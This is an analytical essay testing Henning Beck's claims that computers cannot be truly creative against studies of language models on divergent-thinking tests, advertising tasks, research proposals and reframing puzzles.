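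Pursuing a goal also involves choosing smaller goals. Someone trying to prove a theorem has to decide which smaller statement to try next and which approach to abandon. A model that works for millions of tokens without human input makes such decisions constantly, so it has some of what Holyoak calls autonomy, though not the motivation. A defender of Beck can fairly answer that these choices all serve a purpose that came from outside the model. But upbringing and evolution also do much to shape people's deepest purposes. The difference may be one of degree, although a person has the valuable freedom to turn down a commission and spend the afternoon on something else.

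It is also unclear how much of the limit is technical. Companies sell models that do what customers ask, and they have little reason to build one that prefers its own projects. Present models therefore wait for instructions partly because their makers want them to, and this behavior can't show what a machine built for another purpose would do.

Holyoak himself limits his claim. He compares shoes with footprints. Anything that protects a foot can be a shoe, but only a foot can make a footprint. If a work of art is like a footprint, a machine's poem is a fake however good it is. A cure for cancer is more like a shoe, and he says people would welcome it whoever or whatever found it. The comparison is helpful, but for art it is another argument by definition, since it explains what Holyoak means by authentic art and no poem could prove him wrong.

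The claim is easier to test in mathematics, where choosing goals means asking good new questions, and other mathematicians can judge whether a question is worth their time. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in 2026 that the company's model was not "posing interesting new conjectures" or building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. His remark is better evidence for Beck than anything about chess, but it describes one model at one time.

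### How long is "always"?

In 2016 Beck thought the limit was permanent. He told TÜV NORD that being boring and uncreative is a price computers "will always have to pay", and that they were "still just as dumb as they were a hundred years ago", only faster. If computers only gain speed, "always" is a reasonable conclusion, because a faster machine of the same kind would still lack whatever is missing. In 2017 he repeated the idea, writing that brains, not smartphones, would think up the world's big ideas "auch in Zukunft" (in the future too).

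But Beck also said in the 2016 interview that the brain seems to use shortcuts for learning, and that if people understood them, they could "instantly" improve artificial intelligence. He was talking about recognising cats and smoke detectors, not about creativity. Still, he gives no reason why engineers could copy how the brain learns but never how it comes up with ideas.

His World of Warcraft test doesn't fit with "always" either. Beck names an event that would worry him, and in the book he writes that the human brain remains the measure of all things as long as that event doesn't happen. That sounds like a prediction, which can turn out to be wrong. If computers were uncreative by definition, nothing they did could change that. His concession to Munich Re that a more intelligent machine is conceivable also suggests a prediction, at least about intelligence.

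According to the publisher's blurb for the e-book of Beck's *Irren ist nützlich*, artificial intelligence will not achieve creativity "noch in 100 Jahren" (even in 100 years). Beck gives no such number in his introduction and only rejects the fear that computers will take over the world within a few decades. The blurb's claim is more limited than the one he made in 2016, which had no time limit.

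## Slogans and business models: does AI output count as creative?

In October 2025 Zinn asked Beck whether human creativity might decline as AI takes over more tasks. Beck replied that AI covers "the areas humans aren't good at", which he called the "easy problem" of creativity. Anyone who wants twenty new marketing slogans or ten design drafts can ask a language model. He said AI can't take over the "hard problem" of "questioning business models, products and processes".

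Suppose a video rental shop in the 1990s wants twenty slogans that make its late fees sound friendly. Writing them is easy, but questioning why the shop charges late fees at all is harder. In 1999, Netflix began offering film subscriptions without late fees.

### What Beck concedes

In 2016 Beck ruled out creativity in computers by definition. Nine years later he accepts that they can do part of it, a part he thinks people do badly. This is a large concession, though he doesn't present it as one. He now draws the line between two kinds of work that people do, rather than between people and computers.

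Beck leaves open whether the twenty slogans are creative or only useful. The phrase "easy problem of creativity" suggests that they are creative, because an easy part of creativity is still part of it. But he also says that good ideas "challenge familiar ways of thinking" and that "That's how we create something new." By that standard, the slogans aren't new in the sense he cares about, and the language model is only doing routine work. Under the standard definition, which is simpler to apply, a slogan is creative if it is new and fits the product, and researchers can test both.

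Beck's interview with the Austrian technology site futurezone in November 2026 makes his position less clear. According to Januschewsky, Beck wants good ideas to be labelled "gut gedacht" (well thought) instead of "handgedacht" (thought by hand), the label Dirk von Gehlen had proposed. Beck also says that people can no longer earn money from what AI makes cheap, while questioning and creativity remain scarce.

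If a label ignores where an idea came from, a machine's idea can qualify for it. Scarcity, too, depends on supply and price, and a machine could still occasionally produce something scarce. If Januschewsky's summary is accurate, Beck now claims less than he did in 2025, when he said that AI "can't replace" the hard part.

Januschewsky agrees with the label but objects that somebody has to check whether an idea is well thought out. He cites a field experiment with 758 consultants. GPT-4 improved the work of below-average consultants by 43 percent and that of above-average consultants by 17 percent. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, however, consultants who used it gave wrong answers more often.

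### Ten words and a brick

Most comparisons of people and models use divergent thinking tests. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten words that differ from one another as much as possible. Very creative people choose words like "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane", according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, while an average person might write "cat", "dog" and "hamster". A computer does the scoring. It represents each word by a list of numbers that reflects which other words usually appear near it, and compares all 45 pairs:

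score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the pairs)

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person. But the top half of the human participants averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth had an even larger lead.

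This result shows less of a human advantage than it seems to. The researchers chose the top half using the same scores they then compared, whereas each model's average included its bad lists. At its highest temperature setting, GPT-4's average was higher than 72 percent of the human scores. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79 percent of them, so a model's average can exceed most people's scores and still fall below the average of the top half. The top tenth's lead is harder to dismiss, although some of those people may have scored unusually well that day.

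Findings on average performance also differ. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* used the same test and found that machines did no better on average than diverse groups of people. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The pattern was the same when the models wrote summaries of film plots. Increasing size alone may therefore not be enough for models to outperform the best people.

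The bigger problem is that the test measures only how far apart the words are in meaning. Ten words picked at random from a dictionary would probably score well, but they would be useless to an advertising agency. A test based on unusual uses for a brick is closer to Beck's slogans, because an answer can be original without being useful.

Models have done well on such tests for some time. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found GPT-4 more original than 151 people on three divergent thinking tests. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) point out in their review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, that GPT-4 first produced a large number of answers, which the researchers then cut to match each person's total. In another study, where the model could give only as many answers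 as the people did, its lead was much smaller. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the number of answers may not fully explain the smaller lead.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, asked 100 young adults and three OpenAI models for creative uses of a newspaper and a brick. Each model gave as many answers as the person it was paired with. Raters scored the ideas for novelty and appropriateness, the two parts of the standard definition of creativity. All three models scored higher than the people on novelty, GPT-4o by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The people's ideas were more appropriate than those of the two older models, but not significantly more than GPT-4o's. By the standard definition, GPT-4o's ideas were therefore at least as creative as the people's.

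Young adults given two minutes per object are a weak comparison group. In 2023, the psychologist Jennifer Haase asked 100 people and six AI systems for similar ideas. She says in Adlershof's *Humans and machines are moderately original* that the two groups did equally well on average, but that the best ideas came from people. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity? (2026)* attributes the contradictions between such studies largely to differences in method.

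Models also seem to search for ideas in roughly the way people do. The Max Planck Society's *Creativity in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Surabhi Nath found the same two strategies in people and models. Persistent searchers use up one category before moving to the next, while flexible ones jump between categories. Flexible models had more creative ideas than persistent ones, but in people both strategies worked equally well. The experiment compared the order in which ideas appeared, so it is only weak evidence about whether brains and models work the same way internally.

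### Advertisements and drawings

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test unusually close to Beck's example. They gave 61 people 40 minutes to write an advertising story of at least 600 words for an imaginary 3D television, and gave the models the same task. Raters found the human stories more novel but the AI stories more effective at promoting the product. GPT-4o's stories scored about a third of a point lower on novelty and 0.4 points higher on effectiveness, on a seven-point scale.

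The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and the participants were young adults, not professional copywriters. Still, the result doesn't support a simple verdict, because the AI and the people each did better on one half of the definition. A company that only wants to sell televisions would choose the AI text, so Beck's advice to ask a language model is sound for that company. But his remark that people aren't good at this kind of work is too harsh, because their stories were fresher.

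Researchers led by the University of Barcelona reached a much harsher verdict in 2026, calling AI creativity a "myth". They gave visual artists, non-artists and an image generator the same abstract shapes as a starting point for drawings. Human judges and two AI systems then rated the results for originality, vividness and three other qualities. The artists came first and the non-artists second. The image generator came third with human guidance and last by a wide margin without it.

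The researchers say that creativity "must be studied as a process, not just focused on its results". But their ranking comes from ratings of finished drawings, so it is evidence about results rather than the process. Raters judged pictures from one image generator, Stable Diffusion, less creative than people's drawings. The researchers had trained the generator on the participants' drawings to make the pictures comparable, which may have helped or hindered it.

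The gap between the guided and unguided versions shows that much of what was good in the guided pictures came from the person giving the instructions. The same is probably true of Beck's ten design drafts, since a designer who asks for them has already decided what the thing is for and who will use it.

### When everyone asks the same model

The ratings described so far mostly judge one idea at a time, so they miss how often AI repeats itself. In the word test of Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists. GPT-4, which scored best in the main comparison, used "microscope" in 70 percent. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4 percent. A single list from either model may look imaginative, but someone who reads a hundred of them will soon find them repetitive.

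A higher temperature reduced the repetition and raised GPT-4's scores. It is less useful for slogans, because it can make a sentence incoherent, which isn't a risk with a list of unrelated words. Peeperkorn's experiment with stories found this loss of coherence.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser showed in 2024 that the sameness carries over to the work of people who use AI. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more novel and more useful, and the less creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, but the stories written with it resembled one another more.

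Whether Beck's twenty slogans are novel depends on what other slogans exist. A model can easily avoid repeating itself within one list, but a competitor could ask the same model for twenty slogans and get many of the same ones. Neither company would notice until the slogans were public. A slogan can therefore seem new to everyone who approves it and still fail the novelty requirement in the standard definition of creativity.

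People follow fashions too, and advertising is full of imitation. AI differs in scale, because thousands of companies can consult the same model on the same day. Some of this is avoidable. Huang and colleagues suggest that people write down their own ideas before looking at the AI's, and treat its suggestions only as starting points, but they stress that researchers still need to test these remedies.

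### Research ideas on paper and in practice

A research idea is a more demanding test than a slogan because it has to be new to specialists and also work. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford ran the best-known comparison in 2024, with more than 100 researchers in language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed these alongside proposals from an AI system without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible.

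A year later the same group tested whether such ratings predict the quality of the finished research. They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about the result. Other experts then reviewed the papers. Scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. On several measures the human ideas now scored slightly higher.

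This supports Januschewsky's objection to "gut gedacht". Experts in the field couldn't reliably tell from a written proposal which ideas were well thought out, so a manager who skims twenty suggestions is unlikely to do better. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker can immediately verify a proof.

Models are probably not good judges of their own ideas either. Zhang and colleagues ran the kind of test that Röska-Hardy's essay lacked. They asked people and models to pick the most creative of twelve ideas, four times, and the models made larger errors than the people did. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, so the finding may not hold for the models of late 2026.

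Later work on research ideas has tested more models. Huang and colleagues describe LiveIdeaBench, which gives more than 40 models a single scientific keyword and asks for an idea. A panel of other language models grades the answers. Models' scores on general ability tests were a poor guide to their scores on LiveIdeaBench. Nobody carried the ideas out, which is a serious gap given Si's second study.

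None of these experiments tests Beck's hard problem. Si's group set the topics in advance for both people and AI, so neither had to ask whether the topics were worth researching.

### Can a model question the task?

Some puzzles do require the solver to throw out an assumption. In one that Zhang and colleagues used, two people play five games of checkers with no draws, and each wins an even number of games. The solver has to realize that they aren't playing each other, because otherwise this would be impossible. Across 15 such puzzles, GPT-3.5 scored 20 percentage points lower than people and GPT-4 scored 6 points lower, while GPT-4o scored 6 points higher.

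A different test by the same group gave the opposite result. Participants saw a picture puzzle in which the position of the words matters, such as "ground" above "London" for "London Underground", and chose which of four answers explained it "most creatively". People's accuracy was 31 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's and 46 points higher than GPT-4-turbo's. The researchers conclude that models have trouble seeing a problem in a new way.

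That conclusion is shaky. When the models solved picture puzzles of this kind without answer options, they beat people by more than 30 points. A model that can find "London Underground" unaided can evidently interpret the puzzle correctly. It may have failed the multiple-choice version because it interpreted "most creatively" as a request for a fanciful answer, when the researchers wanted the one correct answer.

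Better support for Beck comes from Huang and colleagues, who report that help from ChatGPT made people's ideas more creative than thinking alone or searching the web did, but that the benefit was larger for incremental than for radical innovation. That is roughly what one would expect if AI is good at producing variants and weaker at questioning the product. In another experiment, a model's suggestions made people more creative on simple tasks but less creative on complex ones, because they got stuck on what the model had proposed. Getting many variants of a bad plan from an assistant can likewise make the plan harder to drop.

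Solving every reframing puzzle would not show that a model can do what Beck describes. Someone who sets a puzzle has planted a false assumption and, by calling it a puzzle, signals that there is something to find. The video shop's owner gets no such signal. If the owner asks a model, "Are late fees a mistake?", and the model recommends subscriptions, the owner has already done the hardest part by doubting the fees. Present-day models have also been trained on text about Netflix, so they could give the right answer from memory.

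A fair test would give people and models an ordinary request, such as the twenty slogans, for a plan with a serious flaw that nobody mentions. The researchers would count how often each group questions the plan before or instead of writing the slogans. They would also need to include sound plans, because objecting to every plan isn't creative. The flaws would have to be new, so that no model could have read about them. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence is a single case, Claude's unrequested 3SUM algorithm.

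### How many people would pass?

Few people question a business model in an average working week. Haase says that human ideas almost always build on something that already exists: "We never generate something genuinely new." Her example is Thomas Edison, who patented an improvement to the light bulb when dozens of versions already existed. By Beck's standard, Edison's bulb was a variant. Edison came closer to the hard problem when he built a power station and sold electric light to whole streets, competing with the gas companies.

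If the twenty slogans the copywriter used to write were creative, then equally new and fitting slogans from a language model are creative too, at least as products. If the model's slogans are only useful variants, so were hers, and most of what advertising agencies call creative work was never creative. Beck can call only her slogans creative if he judges how the slogans came about, which his label "gut gedacht" doesn't cover.

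Beck might accept the harsher conclusion. Januschewsky reports that he jibed in the same interview that for 40 years we have brought people up to behave like machines. If he means this seriously, most people spend their working lives on the easy problem because schools and employers trained them to. The hard problem would then be one that people can solve but seldom do, and Beck would be comparing what AI usually does with what people do at their best.
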